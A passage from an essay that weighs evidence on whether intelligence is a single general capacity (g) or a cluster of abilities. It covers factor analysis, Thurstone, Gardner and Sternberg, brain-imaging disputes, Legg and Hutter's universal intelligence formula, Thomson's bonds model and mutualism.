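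The percentage also depends on how finely the analyst divides up performance. Jensen noted that single test questions drawn at random from a large and varied pool correlate at only about 0.10. If a hundred questions all correlated at 0.10, their first component would explain about 11% of the variance. Adding them into one score would cancel out most of what is peculiar to each question, so about 92% of the variance in that score would come from what the questions share. Whole tests can therefore show a strong general factor even when performances on single questions are only very weakly related.

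Johnson and colleagues gave the same people 42 tests. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. The squared loadings average about 0.38, so the general factor explains roughly 38% of the variance in each test on average. The researchers suggested that it accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they insisted that the rest is not just noise, because different tests can measure it reliably.

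They also tried a model with a general factor for each battery and no group factors, which is Spearman's theory in its strict form. It fitted clearly worse than a model with group factors under each general factor. Spearman was therefore wrong to think that dissimilar tests share only the general factor. His general factor remains, but at the top of a hierarchy with group factors beneath it.

An analyst can also make the general factor disappear by choosing a solution in which all the factors are uncorrelated and each test loads mainly on one of them, as L. L. Thurstone at first hoped to do with his "primary" abilities. This spreads the general factor's variance across the other factors. Jensen called any method that hides a general factor in this way simply wrong. His objection has some force, because different kinds of test still correlate positively and those correlations need an explanation.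 If the analyst allows the group factors to correlate, a general factor reappears. But both solutions can reproduce the same correlations between tests, so the choice between them depends partly on what the analyst finds plausible.

### Whether batteries agree

Raymond Cattell and John Horn doubted that there was a single general factor. As Johnson and Bouchard (2005) recount, they believed that different test batteries would yield different general factors. If so, g would depend on the choice of tests, just as the average price of a basket of groceries depends on what is in it.

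Johnson and colleagues tested this with 436 adults from a study of twins reared apart, most of them twins and the rest mainly spouses and relatives. Everyone took three test batteries from different designers. The first emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, the second emphasised nonverbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third was the Wechsler scale for adults, which mostly uses free answers instead of multiple choice. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately and estimated the correlations among the three factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

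Part of the agreement behind these high figures follows from the positive manifold alone. Any two weighted sums of the same large set of positively correlated tests will be almost identical if all the weights are positive. Johnson and colleagues made this point about an earlier study that compared different ways of extracting g from the same tests.

Sums of *different* tests don't automatically agree, however. Suppose tests correlate at 0.5 on average within each battery but only 0.3 across batteries. As the batteries grow, the correlation between their totals approaches 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. It approaches 1 only if tests correlate as strongly across batteries as within them. This ratio is Spearman's correction formula again, with tests in place of repeated measurements. In 1904 he applied it to twelve pairs of groups of measures and found an average of 1.00, in what was an earlier, crude version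 of the same experiment.

In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson and other colleagues repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The men were close in age and had a somewhat narrow range of ability, and they took many tests of perception and dexterity but few of verbal skill. Most of the correlations between general factors were again at least 0.95. The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, and the lowest was 0.77. Cattell and Horn were therefore right that narrow batteries mix the general factor with a group factor, but the evidence from broad batteries is strongly against them.

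Even so, agreement about people's positions on g has not settled what g is. *More than just 1 g* discusses a puzzle about which ability is closest to it. Among single subtests, those that draw on learned knowledge tend to have the highest loadings on g, but among group factors, fluid reasoning is usually the closest to g. The subtest pattern appears in the data of Johnson and colleagues, where the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, which psychologists often treat as the purest measure of g, had a loading of 0.67 (though in a modified version of the test). This result would be surprising if g were simply the ability to reason about new problems.

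### Weaker correlations among high scorers

The strength of the general factor also seems to depend on how able people are. By 1927, Spearman had noticed that tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, and he called this a law of diminishing returns. In his view, the more g a person has, the less a further increase improves performance.

According to Deary (1996), a main concern of intelligence research before 1970 was whether abilities are more distinct in some groups of people than in others, but the question then received little attention. Detterman and Daniel returned to it in 1989, using the norming samples for the adult and children's Wechsler scales. Detterman, Thompson and Plomin report that the correlations among subtests in that study were more than twice as large in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.6 in one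 group and at 0.3 in another. The first component would explain 64% of the variance in the first group but only 37% in the second. A statement such as "g explains half the variance" would then be true only for some mixture of people.

Restriction of range can't easily explain why test scores correlate less strongly among more able people. If ability follows a symmetrical bell curve, a group at a given distance above the average varies as much as a group at the same distance below it. But tests that are too easy could produce the effect. When many able people get nearly everything right, their scores bunch together at the top and the correlations fall, regardless of how their abilities are related.

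Later evidence mostly supports the finding. Facon (2004), in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, lists about ten studies that confirmed it, but his own did not. He used the norming sample of a French intelligence scale for children aged 4 to 9. For each of the seven subtests, he divided the children into high and low scorers and compared the two groups' correlations among the other six subtests. The correlations did not differ significantly. The effect may develop with age, or it may depend on the test.

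A single general capacity is compatible with either result. If Spearman's diminishing returns are real, the correlations between tests become smaller among able people but remain positive. The effect would, however, rule out the simple one-factor formula, in which a test has the same loading for everyone. The same correlations would also fit another explanation, in which a serious weakness in any one of several basic processes holds back every kind of task, while people without such weaknesses differ mainly in their separate abilities.

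### From the factor to a capacity

In 1904, Spearman attributed the correlations to a common fundamental "function (or group of functions)" and postponed discussing its psychological nature. He therefore left open whether the cause was one function or several, which the fourth step of the argument is supposed to settle. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he later came to think of g as more than a statistic and linked it to "mental energy".

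In his 1994 chapter, Jensen explained that factors describe a pattern of correlations and involve "no reference to causal mechanisms". But in his summary of his book *The g Factor*, reprinted in Ingber's *Statistical mechanics of neocortical interactions* (2000), he described g as a biological property of the brain and the cause of the positive correlations. Detterman (2002) made the weaker claim that g "simply summarizes" the positive relationship between mental tests.

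A single capacity would explain the first three premises. If it affected every test, the scores would correlate, one factor would capture much of what they shared, and different broad batteries would rank people similarly. But any other process that produces the same correlations explains those facts equally well, and Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that many small, overlapping processes could do so. Collecting more batteries with positive correlations can't decide between these explanations, because they all predict such correlations. A single capacity is a slightly simpler explanation, but it has little advantage if the brain contains many small processes anyway.

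A common cause of test scores need not be a capacity. Deary mentions a 1964 study in which Lienert and Crott found stronger correlations between tests when drugs impaired people's performance. Perhaps the drugs affected some people more than others, and those most affected did worse on every test. If so, the general factor in that group would partly measure sensitivity to the drug, which is a common cause of the scores but not an ability to think.

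Defenders of a single capacity therefore need evidence beyond the correlations between test scores, and Jensen offered some. He pointed out that g is related to working memory, reaction times, brain size and the brain's use of glucose, and that a test's g loading is the best predictor of its heritability. If g were only a by-product of schooling or test design, it would be hard to explain why the tests that load most strongly on it are also the most heritable. However, an inaccurate test tends to have both a low loading and a low heritability, so the comparison is fair only after correcting for measurement error. Krakauer also cites evidence of a general factor in mice, which schooling cannot explain.

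Genetic studies address the question more directly. Haworth et al. (2009) note that dozens of family, twin and adoption studies have found g to be substantially heritable. Heritability alone wouldn't show that the same genes affect different abilities, so researchers also estimate genetic correlations. They test whether one twin's verbal score, for example, predicts the other twin's spatial score better for identical twins than for fraternal ones. If it does, some of the same genetic differences probably influence both abilities. Malanchini and colleagues found that their general spatial factor shared 55% of its genetic variance with g, which amounts to a genetic correlation of about 0.74.

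A genetic correlation of that size is good evidence that the positive manifold is partly biological, but it doesn't show that there is a single capacity. One gene can influence several separate processes in the brain, just as a gene that affects connective tissue can influence both the eyes and the heart. Thousands of genes with small effects on many processes could also make abilities correlate without acting through any single process. A defender of the general capacity would have to identify the underlying property and show that differences in it account for the correlations.

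Jensen believed that the physical properties of the brain would decide between the theories, and he described the task as finding the "anatomical and physiological features of the brain that cause g". If there are many such features, as his plural allows, and they vary independently, then g summarises their combined effect and is not a single property of the brain.

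## The argument for a cluster of abilities

If many separate features of the brain contribute to test scores, as Jensen's plural allows, it may be simpler to define intelligence as a set of abilities. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, defined it as a cluster of abilities that enable people to adapt to a wide range of environments, and he mentioned memory, retrieval and problem solving as examples. Legg and Hutter took this definition from his 2003 interview with Jonathan Plucker.

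A nurse who takes a job in a foreign country has to remember the local names of drugs, work out an unfamiliar rota and find her way around a new city. A good memory would help her with the drug names, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. Her intelligence, by Simonton's definition, is the whole set of abilities that gets her through this move and would get her through a very different one.

This is the functional claim, that the abilities belong together because of what they jointly achieve. Simonton doesn't say whether people with good memories also tend to be good at solving problems, or whether anything in the brain causes both abilities, so the positive manifold isn't evidence against his definition.

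In the interview *Dean Keith Simonton* (Yamin, 2021), Simonton describes using the IQ estimates that Catharine Cox made for 301 historical geniuses to study how intelligence relates to eminence. This suggests that he does not object to general scores. He also warns against explaining exceptional achievement by any one variable, because each of the many variables involved can account for only a tiny part of it. But this warning is about achievement, and it would hold even if intelligence were a single capacity.

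Simonton also leaves open how the abilities combine. Suppose one person scores 6 out of 10 on both memory and problem solving, while another scores 10 on memory and 2 on problem solving. They are equal at 12 if adaptation depends on the sum of the scores, but the first is ahead by 36 to 20 if it depends on the product. Simonton's 1999 model of talent multiplies the components, so a person who entirely lacks one gets nothing from the others, but he doesn't commit to this for intelligence.

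Other psychologists in the same collection make stronger claims. Anne Anastasi defines intelligence as a composite of the functions people need for survival and advancement "within a particular culture", so two cultures could require different intelligences. Burt thought that a lack of intelligence would show to some degree in almost everything a child attempts, which one could test by looking for children who are weak in only one respect. Jensen defines intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Taken literally, this makes intelligence a dimension of differences between people, so a person with no one to be compared with would have none.

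Definitions of intelligence as a list of abilities are nearly as old as Spearman's theory. According to an EBSCO reference article, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators in 1921, and most of them equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Such definitions challenged the general factor only once evidence from test scores supported them.

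### Thurstone's primary abilities

In the 1920s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined intelligence as a single capacity for abstraction, which he thought worked by holding back impulses before they turned into action. By 1938 he had replaced this with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, facility with numbers, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He derived them from the scores of 240 university students on nearly sixty tests.

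Thurstone's method depended on rotation, a step in which the analyst turns the factors to a new position without changing how well they reproduce the data. Take two tests of memory and two of reasoning. Suppose that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and tests of different kinds at 0.4. The table shows the loadings before and after a rotation of 45 degrees:

| | First component | Second component | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
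|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each memory test | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Each reasoning test | 0.77 | −0.45 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Share of variance | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Before the rotation, there is a strong general dimension and a weaker one that separates memory from reasoning. Afterwards, memory and reasoning seem to be two abilities of equal importance. Both versions account for 80% of the variance.

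In 1938 Thurstone kept his factors at right angles, which makes them uncorrelated, so he assumed their independence rather than finding it. Spearman and Eysenck each reanalyzed his data in 1939 and found a general factor.

Thurstone later let the factors correlate. If a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on a verbal factor and a rotation test loads 0.7 on a spatial factor, and neither test depends on any other common factor, the correlation between the tests should be 0.8 × 0.7 times the correlation between the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, it should be zero. If the tests correlate at 0.28, the factors must correlate at 0.28 / 0.56 = 0.5. In 1941 Thurstone and his wife Thelma reported that the primary abilities correlated positively among eighth-grade children in Chicago, and that a general factor could account for those correlations. The earlier data came from college students, a selected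 group, which may also help to explain why the general factor had seemed less important.

Thurstone failed to establish that mental abilities are independent. But he was right that Spearman's two-factor theory was incomplete, because verbal and spatial abilities resembling the ones he proposed appear in most large test batteries.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, went further than Thurstone and argued that there are several intelligences. His definition in Legg and Hutter's collection begins "An intelligence" and covers any ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he named seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic intelligence,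 the ability to recognise plants, animals and other natural things.

Gardner chose these intelligences by judging each candidate against eight criteria, not by factor analysis, and he didn't require a candidate to meet all eight. He asked whether brain damage can destroy or spare the ability on its own, and whether savants or prodigies display it in isolation. He also looked for a core mental operation, such as sensitivity to pitch, a characteristic course of development, and a plausible evolutionary history. An intelligence should also be expressible in a symbol system, such as musical notation. Only the last two criteria, support from laboratory experiments and from psychometric tests, directly concern how performances relate to one another. An ability could therefore meet most of the criteria and still correlate with all the other abilities.

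Gardner acknowledged that tests of different faculties, such as language and space, generally correlate positively. (The passage is quoted in *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind?* by RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests and is hostile to his theory.) He answered that most tests rely on language and logic, whatever they are supposed to measure. If a test of musical understanding consists of written questions, it will favour good readers, so its correlation with vocabulary will be weak evidence about musical ability.

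To test the theory, a researcher therefore needs measures that don't depend on reading. For *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences, using nonverbal measures in most domains. She also gave them a test of general ability and a personality questionnaire. She and two colleagues published the results in 2006 and reported a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests generally had lower loadings. RIOT IQ's *The g Factor vs Gardner's Multiple Intelligences* summarises the study as showing that each domain mixes g with other cognitive abilities. Gardner objected that the tests still didn't capture his intelligences, and the researchers replied to him in the same issue of *Intelligence*.

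Two tests per domain is a small sample of something as varied as music or self-knowledge, so the lower loadings are hard to interpret. Still, the results count against Gardner's theory where it differs most from the usual one. If linguistic, logical and spatial intelligence were independent, scores on nonverbal spatial tests should have correlated only weakly with scores on language tests. Bodily skill may well be fairly independent, but a defender of g can agree with that and, like Jensen, not count bodily skill as a mental ability. Correlations can't settle that part of the disagreement, because it is about what the word "intelligence" means.

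### Sternberg and practical ability

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell University, divides intelligence by what people use it for. People use analytical ability to compare and evaluate, creative ability to come up with something new, and practical ability to handle everyday situations. For example, a lawyer might analyse a contract well and think of an ingenious clause, yet fail to notice that her client is about to walk out.

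Sternberg (2019) writes in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* that practical and academic intelligence are only very weakly correlated, even in the United States, and that in other cultures the correlation can be negative. One study he took part in found a negative correlation in rural Kenya, where children who knew more about herbal medicines tended to score lower on vocabulary tests. Families there may have had to choose between schooling a child and teaching the child village skills, in which case the negative correlation would be compatible with one capacity for learning both.

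He also describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who can drive a dog sled between distant villages across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks. Most of their teachers, he says, would die in the attempt. The example shows that the teachers lack a skill that matters there, but a Yup'ik child dropped into a strange city might be as lost as a teacher on the tundra. Simonton's definition requires adapting to a wide range of environments. To find out who is better at that, one would have to put both in a place that neither knows.

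In 2003, Linda Gottfredson attacked Sternberg's claims about practical intelligence. She argued that they rested on a few studies, many of them of selected groups such as managers or students, in which correlations with general ability would be weak anyway. She also argued that his tests of "tacit knowledge", the unspoken know-how of an occupation, measured experience in that occupation. Sternberg replied that she had singled out one part of a research programme supported by many kinds of study. Her objection about selected groups is strong wherever the evidence is a low correlation, but it doesn't explain why the Indian market children struggled to use their arithmetic on school problems.

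Defining intelligence by adaptation has its own problem, because many things besides intelligence help an animal survive. Sternberg points out that cockroaches have existed for about 300 million years, yet nobody ranks them among the cleverest species. He therefore counts the ability to reshape one's environment, or to find a better one, as part of adaptation. He also concludes that people with high IQs who damage the climate are adaptively unintelligent. One could object that such people may understand the damage and not care. Simonton avoids some of this problem by restricting his cluster to cognitive abilities, though he would still have to say which ones.

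### The hierarchy and what it settles

Most researchers now combine a general factor with a set of abilities. John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the factors in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for a string of digits. The middle layer contains about eight broad abilities, or group factors, such as visual perception, and the top layer is g. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model merges Carroll's scheme with the work of Cattell and Horn. Lubinski (2004) reports a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, and adds that specific abilities improve long-range predictions about people's lives.

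Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised, need fuller definitions than Cattell's early ones. Fluid ability is the ability to reason about problems for which past learning is of little help, such as a puzzle made of unfamiliar shapes. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired from a culture and the ability to apply them, as when someone explains what a mortgage is. On average, fluid ability declines from early adulthood, while crystallised ability grows or holds steady for decades. A person of seventy may therefore be slower at the puzzle than at thirty but better at explaining the mortgage. This is some evidence that the two abilities are distinct within a person and not only in the correlations between test scores.

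Cattell thought that people invest fluid ability in learning, which is why those who have more of it usually end up with more knowledge. Johnson and Bouchard question whether the distinction is still useful. They cite evidence that g and fluid ability are effectively equivalent, and they prefer a model that separates verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities. If they are right, reasoning is nearly the same as the general factor and should not be listed on the same level as the other abilities.

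The CHC model accommodates both sides of the old dispute. It includes g, a dimension on which all the broad abilities load, but it also keeps the separate broad abilities, which are a reason to report an ability profile instead of a single score. People who use the model still disagree about its top layer, g. Horn never accepted g and regarded the broad abilities as the highest level that made psychological sense, whereas Carroll thought the evidence for g was overwhelming.

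Analysts also disagree about how g relates to the tests. In a higher-order model, g affects a test only through a broad ability. Suppose verbal ability loads 0.8 on g, a vocabulary test loads 0.7 on verbal ability, and a comprehension test loads 0.5 on it. The tests' loadings on g are 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The part of verbal ability that is independent of g has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the tests' loadings on that part are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. For both tests, the loading on g is 1.33 times the loading on the independent part. In a bifactor model, g and the group factors are independent and both act on the tests directly, so the analyst can estimate each loading freely and this ratio can differ between tests.

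McFarland (2017), in *Evaluation of multidimensional models of WAIS IV subtest performance*, notes that bifactor models have fitted cognitive tests better than higher-order ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. A bifactor model can reproduce any higher-order model by using the same ratios among its factor loadings, so it can never fit worse unless the analyst penalizes its extra free parameters.

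Even if everyone agreed on the hierarchy, we would still not know what g is. In *Theories of Intelligence* (1994), Douglas Detterman regards intelligence as a system of basic cognitive processes, each separate from the others, that work together on any complex task. These processes are much narrower than Gardner's intelligences. One might register a stimulus, and another might hold it in memory. If four uncorrelated processes each correlated at 0.4 with g, each would explain only 16% of the differences in g, but together they would explain 64%. Two children could then have the same low score for different reasons, one because she forgets things quickly and the other because he takes them in slowly. A teacher who knew only the score would not know which child needed which kind of help.

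### Savants and brain injuries

Correlations can show that abilities tend to go together, but not whether one can exist without another. To find that out, researchers study people who have one ability but lack another.

The Macmillan textbook chapter *What Is Intelligence?* describes savant syndrome, in which a person of otherwise limited mental ability has one exceptional skill. People with the syndrome often score low on intelligence tests and may have little or no language, yet some can name the weekday of any date in history. The British artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a detailed panorama of Singapore in five days after a brief helicopter ride over the city.

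Moderately uneven profiles are to be expected even if abilities correlate. Suppose that two abilities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. Among people two standard deviations below average on the first, about 1 in 100 will be at least one standard deviation above average on the second. But only about two in a million will be at least three standard deviations above average, so a savant's gap is much too large to explain as ordinary variation around a correlation.

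Savants are good evidence that a person can be exceptional at some mental tasks without high general ability. They are weaker evidence for Gardner's broad intelligences, because their skills can be extremely narrow and may depend on years of practice. For example, someone who can name the weekday for any date may have memorized the calendar's regular patterns and may be no better than average at other arithmetic.

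Selective brain damage supports a similar conclusion. If one patient loses the use of language but can still find her way around, and another gets lost but speaks normally, the two skills must depend at least partly on different tissue. Psychologists call such a pair a double dissociation. Hebb's patient R.M., who did much better on language tests than on nonverbal ones, could be one half of such a pair.

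A double dissociation shows that two skills don't rely entirely on one mechanism, but it doesn't refute the positive manifold or even a common cause. People with a strong left leg nearly always have a strong right leg, since growth and exercise strengthen both, but someone who breaks the left leg can still stand on the right. Similarly, language and navigation could depend on different parts of the brain and still develop together because the same genes or nutrition affect both.

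Injuries can also lower the general score itself. Gläscher and colleagues (2010) and Barbey and colleagues (2012) compared the location of brain damage with test performance in 241 and 182 patients, respectively. Both studies linked lower general scores to damage in particular frontal and parietal areas and in the pathways connecting them. This fits the view that the general score reflects a limited network better than Eysenck's view that it reflects a property of the whole brain. But damage there would also lower the general score if many separate abilities sent their signals through the same areas and pathways.

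### Two networks or one factor

Adam Hampshire, Adrian Owen and colleagues tried to connect the structure of test scores to the structure of the brain in *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012). More than 44,000 people took twelve cognitive tests on the internet, and sixteen others took the same tests in a scanner that records changes in blood flow. The researchers averaged the brain activity of the sixteen and found two networks, one active in memory tasks and one in reasoning tasks. The tests' loadings on these networks resembled their loadings on the factors from the internet scores. The researchers concluded that the general factor doesn't represent a unitary intelligence, and their university's press release said the study debunked "the IQ myth".

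*A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process* (Haier, Karama and colleagues, 2014) objected that the result depended on the choice of rotation. The original study had used a rotation that forces factors to be independent, as in the table above. Before rotation, the imaging data contained a general factor as strong as the one usually found in test scores. The comment recommended a rotation that lets the factors correlate, so that the data can show how independent they are.

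Their second objection is that averaging the activity of sixteen people removes the differences between them, yet g is about differences between people. The critics compared the method to using average test scores from counties in Massachusetts to explain how individuals in China differ. They also noted that three of the sixteen people didn't fit the two-network pattern, and that the scoring of some internet tests probably made the scores less reliable, which would weaken the first component.

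In their reply, *RE: Comment about ‘Fractionating Human Intelligence’*, Hampshire and Owen (2014) agreed that g could be unitary even if several networks were involved, because the capacities of the networks could be highly correlated. But they argued that brain scans, unlike test scores, can settle the choice of rotation, because researchers can measure how active each region is during each task. Across the twelve tasks, activity in regions of the same network was correlated, by as much as 0.91. Correlations between regions in different networks were not significant, and several were close to zero. The first unrotated brain component correlated at only 0.17 with the first unrotated component of the test scores, so they considered the brain component a poor candidate for a "neuro-g".

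The correlation of 0.17 is weak evidence because it comes from only twelve tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.68. The correlations within each network are much better evidence because they are too high to be chance, and Hampshire and Owen are probably right that the two sets of regions do different work.

But this evidence is about tasks, while the dispute over g is about differences between people. Some tasks rely mostly on memory and others mostly on reasoning, so the two networks can be active at different times in everybody. Averaged scans can't show whether people whose memory network works well also have a good reasoning network. The study therefore supports the view that intelligence depends on several systems, but it doesn't show that their efficiency is uncorrelated across people, as the press release's claim requires. Haier and colleagues concede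 that no imaging evidence had yet supported a single network for g.

### From a list of abilities to a range of environments

A definition by adaptation doesn't have to mention abilities. Legg and Hutter picked out common features from the definitions they had collected: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, concerns success at some goal, and involves adjusting to different goals and environments. They then defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition keeps the end of Simonton's sentence almost word for word but drops memory, retrieval and problem solving. They regard abilities such as learning as implicit, since an agent without them would fail in many environments.

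Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would also apply to animals and machines, and lists of abilities travel badly. Psychologists once considered memory and mental arithmetic hallmarks of human intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. An IQ is no better for this purpose, because it only ranks a person within a group. Legg and Hutter therefore looked for an absolute measure and wrote it as a formula:

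Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that observes and acts, and Υ is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, much as an experimenter rewards a rat with food because the rat can't be told its task. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

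K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra digit, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter see the same preference for simplicity in Raven's matrices, where the right answer continues the simplest pattern that fits. No general procedure can compute K, and its value depends somewhat on the programming language, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test.

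Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 3 and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An all-rounder that expects half the maximum reward in each environment scores 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4. A specialist that gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others also scores 1/4, although only the all-rounder does what Simonton had in mind. In the full sum, an agent needs to do well in a great many environments to get a high score, but a moderate score can still come from very uneven performance.

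A single number for success also doesn't imply a single capacity behind it. The formula depends only on what an agent achieves, so two agents that achieve the same in every environment get the same score, however they work inside. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the top score by using one procedure everywhere. It predicts the future from every computable explanation of the past, giving more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it in full. An agent made of many specialised programs could also score well if it could recognise which environment it was in and switch to the right program.

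## How a general factor can arise without a general capacity

A single capacity is one of several arrangements that would produce a general factor in people's test scores. Psychologists have worked out three of the others in enough detail to use them in calculations.

### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson threw dice to make up scores for imaginary tests. The tests used overlapping groups of dice but had no general factor, yet their correlations fell into the order that Spearman had taken as evidence for one. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) is a history of the dispute that sides with Spearman and follows Thomson's refinements of the idea up to 1951.

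In the mature version of Thomson's theory, a mind contains a great many elements, which he called bonds. He left open what they were, but he mentioned genes, pieces of information, practised skills and habits of thought. People differ in every bond, and having a good value on one doesn't make a good value on another more likely. Each test draws on a random share of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their values on those bonds.

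Suppose there are 100 bonds, and four tests use 64, 49, 36 and 25 of them. Since test 1 uses 64% of all the bonds, it should on average use 64% of the 49 that test 2 uses, which is 31.36. The table gives the expected number of shared bonds for each pair:

| | Test 2 (49 bonds) | Test 3 (36 bonds) | Test 4 (25 bonds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (64 bonds) | 31.36 | 23.04 | 16.00 |
| Test 2 (49 bonds) | | 17.64 | 12.25 |
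| Test 3 (36 bonds) | | | 9.00 |

If every bond has a variance of 1, the sum of 64 independent bonds has variance 64 and standard deviation 8. The standard deviations of the other tests are 7, 6 and 5. Two scores vary together only through the bonds they share, so their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the product of their standard deviations. For tests 1 and 2 this is 31.36 / (8 × 7) = 0.56, and for tests 3 and 4 it is 9 / (6 × 5) = 0.30. All six correlations match those in the table for Spearman's theory, where one factor had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

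The match is no coincidence. If two tests use shares p1 and p2 of N bonds, then:

r12 = p1p2N / √(p1N × p2N) = √(p1p2) = √p1 × √p2

Each correlation is a product of two numbers, one for each test, just as it is with a single factor. The square root of a test's share does the work of its loading. An analyst can therefore take any table that fits one factor with positive loadings, square the loadings, and obtain the shares that make Thomson's model fit equally well. Testing more people wouldn't help, because both theories predict the same correlations. (The formula gives the average over all possible draws of bonds. With 100 bonds, the correlations in a single draw would typically miss it by 0.04 to 0.07, and with 10,000 bonds by less than 0.01.)

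Thomson's model had few followers when Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). Comparing it with Spearman's model of a general factor, they concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two". *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on how to fit Thomson's model to data, reaches the same conclusion, although the two models imply that the brain works in radically different ways.

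*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, suggests looking at the scores themselves instead of their correlations. If one factor determined everyone's expected scores on four tests, a plot of those scores would form a straight line, whereas hundreds of bonds could produce points anywhere. This check would be hard to carry out because noise and Spearman's specific abilities would also move real scores off the line.

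### Evidence for and against bonds

Thomson's theory predicts that tasks using only a few bonds should hardly correlate with one another, while a single capacity should make them all correlate. In 2000 Detterman reviewed studies of very simple tasks and concluded that each correlated with g but not with the others. This seems to favour Thomson. However, the correlation between a simple task and IQ is rarely above 0.30. Even if a single factor were at work, two tasks with loadings of 0.3 would correlate at only 0.09, which is easy to mistake for zero.

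Thomson's model also implies that gains from training should spread unevenly across tests. If practice improved ten of the bonds behind test 1, it would improve, on average, two or three of the bonds behind test 4, and a test that used none of the ten would gain nothing. A defender of a general capacity can accept this result too, by saying that practice improved only the specific part of each score.

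Jensen and Eysenck raised several objections to the bonds theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate highly. A brain injury can destroy one ability and spare the rest, but an injury that destroyed ten random bonds would remove about six of test 1's bonds and two or three of test 4's. Eysenck (1987) also compared the theory with research on reaction times and on the brain's electrical responses, and Tredoux reports that he found the theory unlikely. The reaction-time evidence is stronger, since the Hendricksons' electrical findings failed to replicate.

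These objections mostly count against the assumption that bonds are drawn at random, which Thomson adopted for simplicity. If the bonds for language lie close together in the brain, an injury can easily destroy language alone. But adding an assumption like this for every awkward finding makes the theory very hard to refute, and Jensen complained that the theory was too vague to test directly.

Tredoux instead objects that a bond that can add to the score on any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson merely divided g into parts. The arithmetic partly supports him. A test that uses 64 of the 100 bonds correlates at 0.8 with the sum of all 100, so that sum has exactly the loadings of g. He is also right that Thomson never explained why some tests use more of the mind than others. But the sum is not a capacity, because two people can have the same total and be strong in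 entirely different bonds, and strengthening one bond would not raise the score on a test that doesn't use it.

### Mutualism

Suppose ecologists compare many small lakes and find that those with better water also have more kinds of plants and fish. They could extract a general factor for lakes, but they wouldn't need a single substance to explain it, because clear water helps plants grow and plants can help keep the water clear. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues use this comparison in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) to introduce their theory of mutualism. They propose that a child's abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated by helping one another grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop problem-solving strategies, and good strategies use memory more efficiently.

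They adapted an equation that biologists use for species living together:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

The left side is the speed at which ability i grows. On the right, x_i is its present level, a_i governs how fast it develops, and K_i is the limit it would reach on its own. The first term slows growth as the ability approaches this limit. The second adds growth from every other ability j, and adds more when j is more developed. The coupling M_ij measures how much ability j helps ability i.

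Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. With two abilities and the same coupling m in both directions:

x1 = K1 + m x2 and x2 = K2 + m x1

Substituting one equation into the other gives:

x1 = (K1 + mK2) / (1 − m²) and x2 = (K2 + mK1) / (1 − m²)

Each ability now depends on both limits. If a girl's limits for memory and reasoning are both 3 and m = 0.2, both abilities settle at 3.75. If her limit for memory were 4 instead, her memory would reach 4.79 and her reasoning would rise to 3.96, even though her limit for reasoning is unchanged.

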